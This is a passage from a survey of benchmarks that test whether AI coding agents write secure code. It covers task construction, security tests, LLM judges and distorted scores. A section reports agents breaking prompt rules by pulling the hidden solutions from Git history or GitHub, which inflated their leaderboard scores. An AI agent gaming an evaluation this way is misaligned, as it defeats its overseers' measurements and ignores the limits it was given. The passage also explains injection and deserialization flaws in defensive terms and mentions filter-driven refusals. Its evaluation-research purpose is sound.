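In SecRepoBench, Shen and colleagues keep the gap small but try to avoid this problem. Each task is an unfinished function for the model to complete. They parse the function and find the smallest set of complete code elements that covers the fix. If these contain only security code, they add neighbouring elements to the gap. They also rename one variable that appears both inside and outside the gap, because some models had reproduced the developers' code word for word. After the renaming, they saw no more exact copies. Sun and colleagues use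 similar gaps to study how existing code affects new code.

This format only works when the fix changes a single function, so SecRepoBench has no tasks whose fix spans several functions. The format is also closer to code completion than to asking an agent to build a feature.

SusVibes builds each task by removing a whole feature from a project. An agent reads the security fix and deletes the function, class or group of closely connected helpers that encloses it. The deleted area must be larger than the fix by a set factor, and the agent may not add anything. The solution averages 175 lines, while the fix changes about 30, so most of the work has no obvious connection to security.

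LSCBench creates three tasks from each vulnerability by deleting different amounts of code:

| Task size | What the researchers delete | Mean lines | Median lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that the fix changes | 155 | 94 |
| File | The files that the fix changes | 1,782 | 480 |
| Repository | Those files and source code around them | 4,120 | 2,480 |

A few enormous files pull up the means, so the medians describe a typical task better. The repository task covers the whole repository in only 68 of the 150 cases, where the repository was small enough to empty completely. In the others, the researchers generally stopped at 8,000 lines or 50 files. In nine cases this limit left no room for files beyond those the fix changed, so the repository task deletes the same code as the file task.

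One LSCBench vulnerability comes from a Java service that attaches storage to a computer by running the system's mount command. In the function task, the agent rewrites the method that builds and runs this command. In the file task it writes the whole class, and in the repository task the whole package. In all three tasks, if the program builds the command as a single string and passes it to a shell, a storage path containing a semicolon and a second command will make the shell run that second command too. Passing the parts of the command as a list avoids this.

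Comparing the three sizes shows how an agent handles the same flaw with different amounts of freedom. The function task keeps the original structure, which once led a developer to write the vulnerable version. In the repository task, the agent designs more of the program but has to write many times as much code.

### Writing a neutral request

The request must describe the feature without mentioning the security risk, since the test is whether the agent notices the risk unprompted. Even a purely technical instruction, such as "Pass the mount command's arguments as a list", can reveal the fix. The request also must not require unsafe code. An agent told to "copy the address into the link unchanged" would hardly be at fault for introducing the Wagtail vulnerability.

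An agent writes each SusVibes request after reading the deleted code and the rest of the project. It is told to describe what the software should do but not how, and not to mention security. It must also state any names and interfaces that the hidden tests need. The agent works from the vulnerable code, which doesn't contain the fix that the request might otherwise reveal.

That creates a different risk, that the secure version might contain something nobody could have guessed from the request. Zhao and colleagues therefore have another agent try to link each line of the secure version to something that the request states or reasonably implies. If the agent finds code it can't justify, the process goes back to the deletion step, removes a larger area and writes a new request. This repeats until the request covers the whole secure version.

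Deleting more code helps because it leads to a broader request. Suppose the researchers had deleted only the line in Wagtail that puts an outside address into a link. The request might have been "insert the address", and rejecting dangerous addresses would go beyond it. If they delete the whole function that converts links, the request becomes "turn an editor's links into web page code", which sensibly includes checking the addresses.

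The check also catches fixes that contain unrelated work. If a developer repaired a vulnerability and added a new option in the same commit, the task should fail because nothing in the request implies the option. The check removed only about 30 of the 450 candidates. Its reliability depends on a language model's judgment of what can reasonably be inferred from the request, and the model may infer more than an ordinary programmer would.

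*Last Secure Code Benchmark* uses two agents to write each specification. The first drafts it from the vulnerable project and the tests, without seeing the fix, because, according to the paper, a writer who has seen the fix leaks it. The second agent has the fix, and rewrites any statement that reveals it or requires the vulnerable design so that the statement is true of both the vulnerable and fixed versions. The five experts then spent 20 to 45 minutes per vulnerability reviewing the result. On 30 tasks that two experts reviewed separately, they agreed more than 93% of the time. For SecRepoBench, Shen and colleagues instead showed GPT-4o both versions, asked it to describe what they had in common, and removed any security instructions by hand.

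Wording that is true of both versions can still be a hint. One LSCBench task comes from libheif, a library that reads image files. Some images in these files are built from others, which the file should list. The vulnerable code takes the first item from this list without checking that there is one, so a malformed file makes it read memory it shouldn't. In the specification, the result for an image with no listed references "is left open". This mentions the one case that matters for security, though it doesn't tell the agent what to do. A user asking for the feature would be unlikely to bring up that case.

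Chen and colleagues had a language model write the SecureVibeBench requests from the commit that introduced each vulnerability and related records, then checked the requests by hand. They rejected a request to enlarge a memory buffer because it included the code for doing so. One accepted request asks for code that computes a value on a curve. For whole-number types, the code must raise the value to the type's minimum if it is too low, but only assert that it isn't too high. An assertion stops the program if a condition is false, but developers often leave assertions out of the version of a C or C++ program that users run. The request doesn't mention security, but it specifies how to handle each limit, so an agent that follows it has less room to be safer or more careless than the original developer.

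These requests are also longer than what most people type into a coding tool. They average 200 words in SecureVibeBench, and the statement for an LSCBench function task is about 250 lines long. This is partly because the requests have to specify the names that hidden tests use. A test that calls verify_password() will fail if the agent gives the function another name, however good the code is.

### Checking that a task works

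Before using a task, researchers run its tests on versions of the project whose status they know. SusVibes requires these results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied (feature deleted) | fail | fail | The task is not already solved |
| Vulnerable (just before the fix) | pass | fail | The security tests detect a flaw that the functional tests miss |
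| Fixed | pass | pass | A working and secure solution exists |

The vulnerable version is the most informative for checking the tests, because it should pass the functional tests but fail the security tests. If it also failed the functional tests, an agent could discover the flaw through ordinary testing, and the task would no longer measure whether the agent considers security. If it passed the security tests, those tests would not be detecting the vulnerability.

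SecureVibeBench cannot use the first row in this form, because its starting code is a complete program that resists the known attack. For SecRepoBench, Shen and colleagues confirm that the proof of concept crashes the program before the fix but not after it. They also need functional tests that run the unfinished function, so they add a command to the function that prints a message and check which tests produce it.

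The project must run before any of this is possible, and old projects often need particular versions of Python and dozens of other packages. Zhao and colleagues had an agent follow each project's own build files or documentation to set it up in a container, an isolated environment with everything the program needs. Only 200 of about 420 tasks survived this stage and the checks in the table, the largest loss after the initial selection. LSCBench lost fewer, with 247 of 326 selected vulnerabilities passing every check, probably because CVE-Factory had already made its projects run. The researchers then chose 150 of the 247 to balance languages and weaknesses.

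As an unusual extra control, LSCBench pastes every line that the fix adds into the vulnerable code as a comment, then runs the security tests. Comments have no effect on a program, so the tests must still fail. This catches tests that search the source code for certain words instead of attacking the running program. Many of CVE-Factory's original security tests searched the source text, and the experts replaced the tests for every public vulnerability they selected.

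These checks show that the tests can distinguish between two known versions of the code. But an agent will write a third version, and a test written around the developers' solution may reject a different one that is just as safe. Five engineers therefore reviewed the security tests of the remaining 200 SusVibes tasks and revised many of them, leaving 186 tasks. Researchers also have to remove copies of the deleted code, which can remain in the project's history or installed packages.

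### What the benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Languages | Tasks | Average lines to write | Kinds of weakness (CWEs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | C, C++ | 318 | part of one function | 15 |
| SecureVibeBench | C, C++ | 105 | 42.5 | 11 |
| SusVibes | Python | 186 | 175 | 79 |
| LSCBench | Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP, Go | 450 | 155, 1,782 or 4,120 | 24 |
| RealSec-bench | Java | 105 | one function | 19 |
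| AuraGym | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | 679 | not reported | 177 |

A benchmark's task count can overstate how many independent cases it contains. LSCBench's 450 tasks cover only 150 vulnerabilities, and 16 of SecureVibeBench's 105 tasks come from a single project, the text-rendering library HarfBuzz.

SusVibes covers 79 kinds of weakness in 186 tasks, an average of between two and three tasks per kind, which is too few to show how well an agent avoids any one of them. LSCBench covers fewer kinds, but they include 21 of the 25 that MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, ranked as most dangerous in 2025. By the LSCBench paper's count, SusVibes includes 16 of those 25 and SecureVibeBench includes 7.

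The effects of programming language and vulnerability type are also hard to separate. In LSCBench, 17 of the 23 C vulnerabilities are memory errors, while none of the 22 PHP vulnerabilities are. If an agent does better in C than in PHP, the cause may be the language or the type of vulnerability.

### What this method cannot produce

Benchmarks made from vulnerability fixes include only features that developers built insecurely at least once, so their scores do not estimate how often an agent's code is vulnerable in everyday work.

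The method also favours flaws that a test can trigger in a container. Researchers can't easily build a task from a mistake that is dangerous only in combination with a company's network settings or a service they don't have. Flaws in private software are also hard to turn into tasks. The 35 Java vulnerabilities in LSCBench are a partial exception, but only because experts with access to such code recreated its flaws by hand.

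Agents may also make mistakes that people don't. A task built from an old fix tests for the mistake a developer made, and an agent can avoid that mistake but make another. When Chen and colleagues ran static analysis on agents' SecureVibeBench edits, the new warnings covered 16 kinds of weakness, while the tasks cover 11. These warnings are only weak evidence of new kinds of mistakes, because static analysis raises so many false alarms.

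Generating tasks from scratch removes some of these limits. AutoBaxBuilder, which Wang and colleagues describe in *AuraForge*, uses language models to invent web applications along with functional tests and attacks, and people verify each scenario. It has produced 560 tasks from 40 scenarios, without needing a developer to have made each mistake first. But the tasks cover only 11 kinds of weakness, all in the server side of web applications. Neither old fixes nor invented scenarios can supply a test for a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of yet.

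## Checking a finished edit

After an agent finishes an edit, a benchmark has to check whether the edit works and whether it is secure. Either check can accept a bad edit or reject a good one.

### Whether the project builds

The easiest check is to build the project. This catches an unclosed bracket or, in many languages, a call to a function that doesn't exist, but a program that builds can still give wrong answers. The check catches even less in Python, where most projects have no separate build step and many mistakes only show up when the faulty line runs.

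In Chen and colleagues' SecureVibeBench experiments, about 40% of the incorrect edits from SWE-agent and OpenHands did not compile, about 40% compiled but failed the functional tests, and about 15% were missing because the agent returned nothing. A missing edit passes a build check because the project already built without it. SWE-agent failed 61% of its attempts, so a build check alone would have accepted roughly three quarters of all its attempts, nearly twice as many as the tests did.

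### Functional tests

A functional test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SecureVibeBench tasks come with 434 such tests on average, SusVibes tasks with 67 and LSCBench tasks with 11. Many of a project's tests exercise code that the edit never touches and mainly show whether the edit broke something else, so more tests don't necessarily mean a more thorough check of the edit.

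A wrong edit passes its tests when none of them uses an input that triggers the error. Suppose an agent edits verify_password() so that it compares only the first eight characters of each password. The function would pass tests that use the correct password and one completely different password, but "sunshine1" would now open an account whose password is "sunshine2".

The opposite mistake happens when a test requires something that the request left open. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, tested programs that models wrote from a description alone, without an existing project. They read 15 programs that had failed functional tests, and in 14 the problem was the form of the answer or the interface rather than the calculation. Some wrapped the answer in extra formatting, raised a different type of error than the test required, or ran as a command instead of a web service. The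 descriptions often didn't specify these details, so it is hard to attribute all of the failures to the models. An existing project settles many of these details because its other code already calls the missing function in a particular way.

A test can also fail because of the environment it runs in. Patir and colleagues examined 120 failed C++ programs by hand and found that 24 of them, or one in five, had failed for reasons other than errors in the model's code. The test environment lacked a library in 22 cases, and the software that ran the programs was faulty in the other 2.

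Even established benchmarks have such problems. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), who studied the security of patches written for SWE-bench, compared its test set with reviewers' notes on its tasks. The reviewers had marked 1,160 of the 2,294 tasks, about half, for vague descriptions, problematic tests or similar faults. This figure doesn't separate bad tests from bad descriptions, or overly strict tests from overly lenient ones.

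### Comparing behaviour with the reference patch

In SecureVibeBench, an edit must behave like the developers' patch on every project test that passed, so a test that was already broken in an old project doesn't count against the agent.

This method treats the developers' patch as correct, even though it introduced the vulnerability. Suppose their version truncates names that are too long, and one of the project's tests expects this. An agent's edit that rejects those names may be safer, but it counts as incorrect.

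The comparison can also miss differences. It covers only the inputs the tests use, and some projects' test reports are less detailed than others. If a report gives a single result for a whole group of tests, two versions that fail different tests in the group look the same.

### Security tests that fit one solution

The developers' security tests in SusVibes can reject a secure solution that differs from their own. The five engineers who reviewed these tests for Zhao and colleagues found out how common the problem was:

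| What the engineers found | Share of security tests |
|---|---|
| Checks the security property and accepts any secure solution | 49.5% |
| Checks the security property but may reject some unusual secure solutions | 44.0% |
| Depends on the developers' own solution | 6.5% |

About half of the original tests could therefore have marked a secure edit as vulnerable. The engineers judged that they could repair 92.1% of the middle group by editing the test code. They revised the tests in the last two groups, then cross-checked the results in a second round.

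Some tests probably still depend on one particular solution. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, a public SusVibes test for Django checks whether the program calls a particular protective function. Django's own test for the username leak similarly counts calls to the slow hash. An agent could instead close that leak by making every refusal take the same fixed time, but the test would reject the edit. Counting calls may be the best available compromise, because tests that measure time are unreliable.

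Developers' tests also accept some vulnerable edits, because they cover only the misuses that the developers thought of. Suppose an agent's version of the Wagtail function blocks addresses beginning with "javascript:" but not "JavaScript:", which browsers treat the same way. It would pass a test that uses only the lower-case spelling. Partial defences like this are common in model-written code. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed security tests because of how they handled input, and nine contained a defence that looked reasonable but did not cover the attack. A test suite with one or two obvious attacks would probably have passed some of these programs. SusVibes has 3.5 security tests per task on average, and LSCBench has 6.8.

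### Tests that a comment can pass

Some security tests never attack the program. Many of the CVE-Factory tests that experts replaced for *Last Secure Code Benchmark* were of this kind. Some searched the patched file for a keyword or for the wording of an error message. Others checked whether a package's name appeared in a list, or never loaded the project. One set searched a web page for certain text, and adding a single comment line was enough to pass it.

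A test of this kind accepts a vulnerable edit that contains the right words and rejects a secure edit that uses different ones. The experts therefore worked with a coding agent to write new tests that attack the running program from outside, for instance through a web address or the command line, and then check what happened. The functional tests use the same route into the program, so an edit that stopped an attack on file uploads by disabling uploads would fail them.

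The comment control pastes the fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which exposes any remaining test that only searches the text. It can't detect tests that depend on one particular solution. For example, a test that counts calls to a protective function passes the control because comments don't call functions, but it can still reject other secure solutions.

A test that runs the program can still miss a vulnerability if it checks the wrong thing. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* gives an example from SALLM, an older benchmark of short Python programs. One SALLM test is supposed to catch programs that delete a protected file, but it only checks for an expected error message, not whether the file is still there. A program that deleted the file and then printed the message would pass.

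### Replaying a proof of concept

SecureVibeBench and SecRepoBench run a known vulnerability's proof of concept on the agent's version of the code. Reading slightly past the end of an array often has no visible effect, so programs tested this way are usually compiled with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't.

If a sanitizer reports the original error, that is strong evidence that the edit contains the flaw, however the agent chose to write the code. If the program handles the input safely, the result shows much less, because the edit could still contain other flaws.

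An edit that passes the test could even contain the original vulnerability. Suppose the saved file is an image whose header gives a count of 300 colours, although the file contains only 200. The original code uses that count without checking it and reads past the end of the colour list. An agent's version rejects any file with a count above 256 but never compares the count with the contents. It passes because it rejects the saved file, but it would still read past the end of the list if a file had a count of 250 and contained only 200 colours.

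Patir and colleagues note that a program may also crash for an unrelated reason before an attack takes effect, which can look like a successful defence. Requiring the edit to pass the functional tests as well rules out many such cases, but not those where the program works normally and crashes only on unusual input.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it and can find flaws that nobody has written a test for. The simplest tools search for risky patterns, such as any use of eval(), a function that runs text as a program. More advanced tools follow data through the code and warn if user input can reach a dangerous operation without being checked.

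The warnings that make an edit "suspicious" in SecureVibeBench come from Semgrep, a tool with more than 2,400 rules. For their check of 120 flagged pieces of code, Chen and colleagues took 40 from each of three scaffolds and sorted them into three groups:

| Judgment after examination | Share |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 11.4% |
| Risky under some conditions | 39.0% |
| Harmless | 49.6% |

There were more than four false alarms for every confirmed vulnerability. The tool's accuracy depends on how you count the warnings about risky code that was not confirmed to be vulnerable. If they count as correct, half of all the warnings were right; if not, about one in nine were. The warnings are useful for choosing which code a person should read, but they are too unreliable to be the only reason for rejecting an edit.

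Static analysis also misses whole kinds of flaws. The agent's verify_password(), with its early return, contains no dangerous call and sends no user input anywhere it shouldn't go. The flaw in the session library is a missing check on a login's age. A general rule would have no suspicious line to flag in either case.

### Three tools, a vote and a human reader

Using several tools might catch more flaws, but it also brings in each tool's false alarms. Chen and colleagues decided against it for this reason, adding that different tools often flag different parts of the same code. Sajadi and colleagues had patches for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues, far too many to read, and tried to get the benefits of several tools with a filter:

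1. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit, a tool for Python, on every changed file before and after the patch, and kept only the new warnings.
2. They kept a file only if at least two of the three tools gave new warnings about it.
3. One of the researchers read every remaining warning and discarded those that were harmless.

The tools only have to flag the same file, not the same line. In one patch by OpenHands, Semgrep flagged line 66, where the program saved data in an unsafe format, and Bandit flagged line 97, where the program loaded the data again. Both warnings concern the same problem, but a vote on individual lines would have discarded them. However, two unrelated false alarms in one file also count as agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that large or heavily changed files have more chances to pass the vote.

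The human reader assumed that an attacker could control the input of any function and kept a warning if the code had no adequate check on that input. This assumption is sensible for a library that strangers will use, but it may count some functions as vulnerable when they only receive safe values. The reader discarded warnings about the weak hash function SHA-1 where the program used it only to label content, and warnings in test files and throwaway scripts. This removed a large share of the warnings for some agents. Of the 195 warnings about OpenHands patches that passed the vote, the reader kept only 44, mostly because the others concerned tests, scripts for reproducing bugs or tools that the agent had left behind.

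To check whether the vote had discarded real flaws, the researchers read 60 of the discarded warnings, 20 from each tool. Six were about insecure code that a patch had added. The sample is too small to estimate how many flaws the vote misses, but the vote discarded more than a thousand warnings about patches from Llama 3.3 alone, so even a low rate of real flaws among them would matter. The method also misses flaws that none of the tools can detect. It therefore gives minimum counts, which are better for comparing large groups of patches than for deciding whether one patch is safe.

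### A language model as the judge

Sometimes even a real attack produces the same visible result in a safe program and an unsafe one. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that each receive a path to a file outside the permitted folder. Both return nothing and exit normally, but the first tries to open the file and then fails, while the second immediately rejects the path. A test that compares outputs would pass both, although the first program might return the contents of a different file.

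Their system, DualGauge, has a language model judge what a program did as well as what it returned. It evaluates function and security together in four steps:

1. A model writes a program for one of 307 descriptions, in Python, C++ or JavaScript.
2. An agent gets the program running in a container. It may install missing packages or correct its own launch script, but it may not repair the program.
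3. The system runs the program on the test inputs and records its output and which lines ran.
4. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, reads the program, the input, these records and a statement of the required behaviour, then decides whether the program passed. If it meets an unfamiliar library, a stronger model looks up the documentation.

DualGauge's judge accepts any defence that works, which avoids the main weakness of tests written around one solution. In one task, one program refused a path outside the permitted folder, and another worked out where the path led and checked that it was inside the folder before using it. DualGauge counted both as secure. A third program tried to confine the path with os.path.join(), a Python function that joins two parts of a path but drops the first part if the second starts with a slash. Given such a path, the program listed a system folder's contents,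 and DualGauge counted it as insecure.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 307 results by hand, 154 for function and 153 for security. They also gave the same cases to two stronger models:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5 medium | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.942 | 0.845 | 0.891 |

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people agreed with, and recall is the share of the people's passes that the judge also passed. F1 combines the two into one number, which is 1 if the judge and the people agree completely. GPT-5 nano failed about 11% of the results that people passed, and about 9% of its own passes were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly passed fewer results but wrongly failed more. The stronger models were hardly better overall, perhaps because the judge only has to decide whether one given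 attack succeeded.

The table mixes functional and security cases. On the security cases alone, F1 was between 0.84 and 0.88 under four wordings of the judge's instructions. F1 varied by type of flaw. It was about 0.92 for input validation but between 0.67 and 0.75 for code and SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a program or a database query. The injection figures come from only five or six cases each, so they could easily change with a larger sample.

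The judge's errors matter less for ranking models than for judging a single program. The researchers simulated these errors thousands of times, and the top model stayed first in at least 98.7% of the simulations. The absolute scores are less certain, because a program has to pass every test to count as a success. If a judge wrongly fails 11.5% of good results, independently each time, a perfect program with five tests passes all of them only 54% of the time. DualGauge's joint pass rates may therefore be too low.

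These results also don't show how well such a judge would handle a patch to a large project. DualGauge's programs are self-contained, so the judge can read all of the code. To judge the early return in verify_password(), it would need the code elsewhere in Django that handles unknown usernames.

### One edit under several checks

An LSCBench task shows how much the choice of check matters. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* describes how the model Kimi-K3 rewrites a deleted Java file that lets users import an archive of data. The specification requires each entry in the archive to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping". YAML is a text format for structured data, and a mapping is a list of names with their values. The specification lets the model choose the parsing method.

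Kimi-K3 read eleven other files and wrote a class of 207 lines. Its parsing code came down to one call, shown here next to the safer approach that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used:

```
Kimi-K3:      new Yaml().load(text)
Safer edits:  parse text using SafeConstructor
```

By default, this YAML library creates objects of any Java class named in the file it loads. An attacker can upload an archive containing such a class name, which may allow them to run their own code on the server. SafeConstructor creates only simple values such as text, numbers and lists.

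Kimi-K3 compiled the project and wrote 27 checks of its own. Through them it found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and it ended with 33 checks, all of which passed. The benchmark's hidden tests then gave a different result:

| Check | Result for Kimi-K3's edit |
|---|---|
| The project compiles | pass |
| The agent's own 33 checks | pass |
| 14 hidden functional tests | pass |
| 4 hidden security tests | all four fail |

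The edit and the reference patch pass the same 14 functional tests, so comparing them on those tests would have shown no difference. A security test that searched the file for the word "SafeConstructor" would have rejected the edit, but it would have accepted the same code with that word in a comment. Replaying an attack on another part of the import feature would not have revealed the YAML flaw.

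A static analysis tool could have caught the flaw if it had a rule against this way of loading YAML. But the rule might also flag harmless calls in a program that only loads files its own developers wrote. Under Chen and colleagues' scheme, the warning would have made the edit suspicious. Under the vote used by Sajadi and colleagues, the warning would have counted only if a second tool had also warned about the file. Bandit only reads Python, so both CodeQL and Semgrep would have had to warn.

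Kimi-K3's edit failed all four security tests, which proves that it is vulnerable, because the attacks worked on the running program. A failed test proves a vulnerability only if it shows an attack succeeding. A test that fails because the program lacks an expected function call doesn't show that. The edits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol passed all four tests, which proves only that those attacks don't work on them. An archive that unpacks to an enormous size, for example, might still bring the server down.

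## What can distort the scores

Even perfect tests would not guarantee a fair score. An agent may find or remember the solution instead of working it out, and the tasks may be unlike everyday work or too few to tell two agents apart.

### Solutions in the project's history

Most software projects record their commits with a program called Git, which can also show any old version of a file. The first version of SusVibes left this record in the projects it gave to agents. An agent asked to rewrite a deleted function could therefore look up the original, including the security fix, even though the prompt prohibited this.

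In *Agent Security League*, Compagna (2026) reran SusVibes with newer models for Endor Labs, which sells software security tools. Some of the scores were implausibly high. In SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a joint pass rate of 64.0%, compared with a best result of 12.5% in the original study. Records of the runs showed that the scores were high because agents had retrieved code they were supposed to write. In a task from the login library requests-kerberos, for instance, an agent recovered the four required methods with three Git commands.

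To find such copying, Compagna's software flagged runs whose commands read the history or fetched code from the web, runs whose patch closely resembled the developers' own, and runs that passed a test that almost no solution could pass without copying. A language model then examined the evidence for each flagged run and judged whether the agent had copied.

The third signal came from faulty tests. In a task from Jinja, a library for building web pages, the security test requires the error message "Spaces are not allowed". One agent rejected the dangerous input safely but failed the test because it worded its message differently. Compagna found 21 tasks of this kind and left them out of the final scores, which cover the other 179. Agents were still run on the 21 tasks to detect copying, because an agent that produces the exact wording has probably copied it.

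The correction had a drastic effect on four systems. The last three in this table held the top places on SusVibes's public leaderboard:

| System | Joint pass rate before | Runs with confirmed copying | Joint pass rate after | Rate among the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent | 64.0% | 163 of 200 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 48.0% | 142 of 200 | 1.5% | 5% |
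| GLM-5 in OpenHands | 40.5% | 93 of 200 | 5.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 36.5% | 99 of 200 | 5.0% | 10% |

Compagna calls the change in Claude Opus 4.6's score a 42-fold distortion, which is too strong because the corrected rate counts every copied solution as a failure, and the agent might have solved some of those tasks without copying. In the 37 runs without copying, it produced 3 edits that worked and were secure, or 8%. The same model later scored 8.4% in Claude Code under stricter instructions. The leak therefore seems to have inflated its score about eightfold, which still makes the original score too unreliable to use.

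The leak probably had little effect on the original SusVibes results. Compagna also ran two of the 2025 models from that study, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the original prompt and kept those runs because they showed no copying.

### Solutions on the network

After Compagna hid the Git history and blocked the commands that read it, some agents downloaded the code from GitHub instead. In a task from the programming language Vyper, an agent downloaded the fixed file and submitted a patch identical to the developers' own. Claude Opus 4.6 used such downloads in 2% of 200 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the scaffold Cursor, did so in 28.5%.

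Compagna then wrote a longer prompt, listing the forbidden shortcuts and warning that an automatic check would mark copied solutions as failures. Detected copying became negligible. This remedy depends on the agent following the prompt and on the detector flagging any copying that still occurs.

Cutting off the network is more reliable. Sun and colleagues did this in their C and C++ experiments. They then searched the records of 200 runs per agent for attempts to fetch a project's original source code. GPT-5.6-Sol tried in 50.0% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 in 3.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.0%. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never tried. Every attempt failed because the containers had no connection. With one, up to half of GPT-5.6-Sol's results might have been copies. GPT-6 Astra is newer and comes from the same company, so these attempts don't simply become more common as models improve.

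Looking up old code is a normal part of programming, but the SusVibes prompt forbade it. Compagna (2026) argues in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that an agent that ignores such a limit would be more dangerous in a company's own code, where it may have access to passwords and customer data. Somebody who asks for a new feature usually has no finished version for the agent to find, so a benchmark score that depends on finding one is weak evidence about that user's code.

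### Cleaning the test environment

A project can contain copies of the deleted code in many places besides its history. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* removes compiled programs, Java archives that still hold the original classes, installed copies of the project's Python modules, and download caches that may contain the published package. It keeps the third-party libraries the project needs.

The researchers also flatten each container image (the file from which a container starts) into a single layer, because a file deleted in one layer can survive in an earlier one. They do the cleaning before checking that the vulnerable and fixed versions give the expected test results. If the cleaning breaks a project, the check fails and the project drops out of the benchmark, so the breakage doesn't count against agents' scores.

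Agents on LSCBench have no network access, which can lower their functional scores. In the task about importing YAML files, Maven, the tool that builds the Java project, failed because it could not download what it needed. Kimi-K3 and Claude Fable 5 found the required libraries inside the container and compiled without Maven. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed the failure to the network, reread its code and submitted it. The code called a method that doesn't exist, so it did not compile. With a connection, the build would have exposed this mistake. DeepSeek still chose to submit uncompiled code, but the missing connection may have contributed to its low functional pass rate.

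### Remembered code

Most benchmarks use public projects that were probably in the models' training data, and cleaning the environment doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues used two language models to look for statements that an agent remembered a project's original code. GLM 5.3 made such statements in 64.0% of its reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do. It was the only agent whose reasoning the researchers could read. Agents almost never mentioned remembering code in their ordinary messages, so the other models may have recalled it just as often without anyone seeing it. The 64.0% figure includes uncertain and failed attempts to remember, and nobody checked whether the recalled code was right.

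A model's security score rises if it recalls the repaired version of the code and falls if it recalls the vulnerable one. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, security experts read 20 failed attempts by each of the six models. They found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 copied original code word for word more than any other model.

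Like the original vulnerable code, GPT-5.6-Sol's code for the task from the image library libheif took the first item of a list without checking whether the list was empty. The program crashed on every malformed image in the tests. The other five models' code handled an empty list safely.

The experts read only failed attempts, so they could not have found cases where remembering the fix helped a model pass. Their audit shows that memory can do harm, but not whether it lowers scores overall. The 35 Java vulnerabilities allow a rough comparison, because experts modelled them on private code that the models are unlikely to have seen. Claude Fable 5 had a joint pass rate of 34% on the Java tasks and about 22% on the rest, while GPT-5.6-Sol had 16% on Java and about 27% on the rest. The Java tasks also involve different kinds of flaw, which could explain either result, so the overall effect of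 memory is still unclear.

SecRepoBench renames a variable to make exact copying from training data less likely, but a model can still reproduce logic it memorized. It is better to test on private code or on vulnerabilities that developers fixed after the model's training ended.

### Attempts that stop early

AI companies put filters on their models to prevent misuse, such as in cyberattacks, and these can interrupt harmless work. Anthropic's filter interrupted some of Claude Fable 5's LSCBench attempts. The paper doesn't report how many, but only 40 of the model's 450 edits did not work, which limits how much the filter could have lowered its score. Of the edits that worked, 27.6% were secure. If the filter had caused all 40 failures, and the model would otherwise have completed those edits and secured them at the same rate, its joint pass rate would have been 27.6% instead of 25.1%.

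Filters can also interfere with the researchers' work. Sun and colleagues used the older Claude Opus 4.8 as one of their judges of remembered code because Claude Opus 5.5 often refused the task.

A spending limit has a similar effect. When Compagna first ran Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-agent, 78 of its 200 edits were incomplete, and in 41 of those the agent had reached the scaffold's default limit of $5 per task. Compagna then let agents resume up to five times and gradually raised the limit to $15. Without this change, the score would have depended partly on the budget.

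### Unusual tasks

Benchmarks built from vulnerability fixes contain only features that a developer once got wrong, and LSCBench favours the difficult ones. Of 1,177 candidate public vulnerabilities, 536 met the researchers' requirements. The researchers drew 226 of these and later gave priority to the most severe kinds of flaw. Scores on these benchmarks don't measure how often agents introduce vulnerabilities in everyday work.

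The benchmarks measure how often an agent introduces a vulnerability in tasks with security risks, but not how common such risks are in ordinary work. Suppose an agent introduces a vulnerability in 70% of risky changes. If one in twenty ordinary changes carried a similar risk, 3.5% of the agent's changes would be vulnerable. If one in five did, the figure would be 14%. The SWE-bench patches that Sajadi and colleagues examined are closer to everyday work because nobody chose those tasks for their security risks.

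Choosing hard tasks matters less when comparing agents, since they all face the same ones, but the mix of flaws still affects their total scores. Across LSCBench's six models, the joint pass rate was 34.3% on memory errors but 0.7% on tasks that risked exposing private information. The same agents would score higher on a benchmark with a larger share of memory errors.

A benchmark could also favour a model that helped to build it. Alibaba's Qwen team worked on LSCBench, and its model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the benchmark's tests and specifications and was then evaluated on it. The model came third, with a joint pass rate of 22.0%, and the paper reports no sign of an advantage. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have come fourth or fifth without one.

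### Small samples

Claude 4 Sonnet's joint pass rate of 11.8% on SusVibes means that 22 of its 186 edits were both working and secure. On another 186 tasks of the same kind, the number would probably be a little different. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, the usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on N tasks is:

```
p ± 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / N )

0.118 ± 1.96 × √( 0.118 × 0.882 / 186 )  =  0.118 ± 0.046
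```

The margin of error is 4.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 7% to 16%. Conditional security rates are less certain because they cover only the working edits. Claude's rate is 20.7%, plus or minus about 8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 35.5%, plus or minus about 16 points, because it comes from only 34 edits. Chance alone could explain the gap between those two rates.

On LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6-Sol by 25.1% to 24.7%, a difference of two tasks (113 against 111). Both models succeeded on 62 tasks, Claude alone on another 51, and GPT-5.6-Sol alone on another 49. Tossing a coin for each of those last 100 tasks would usually give a less even split, so the two models are effectively tied.

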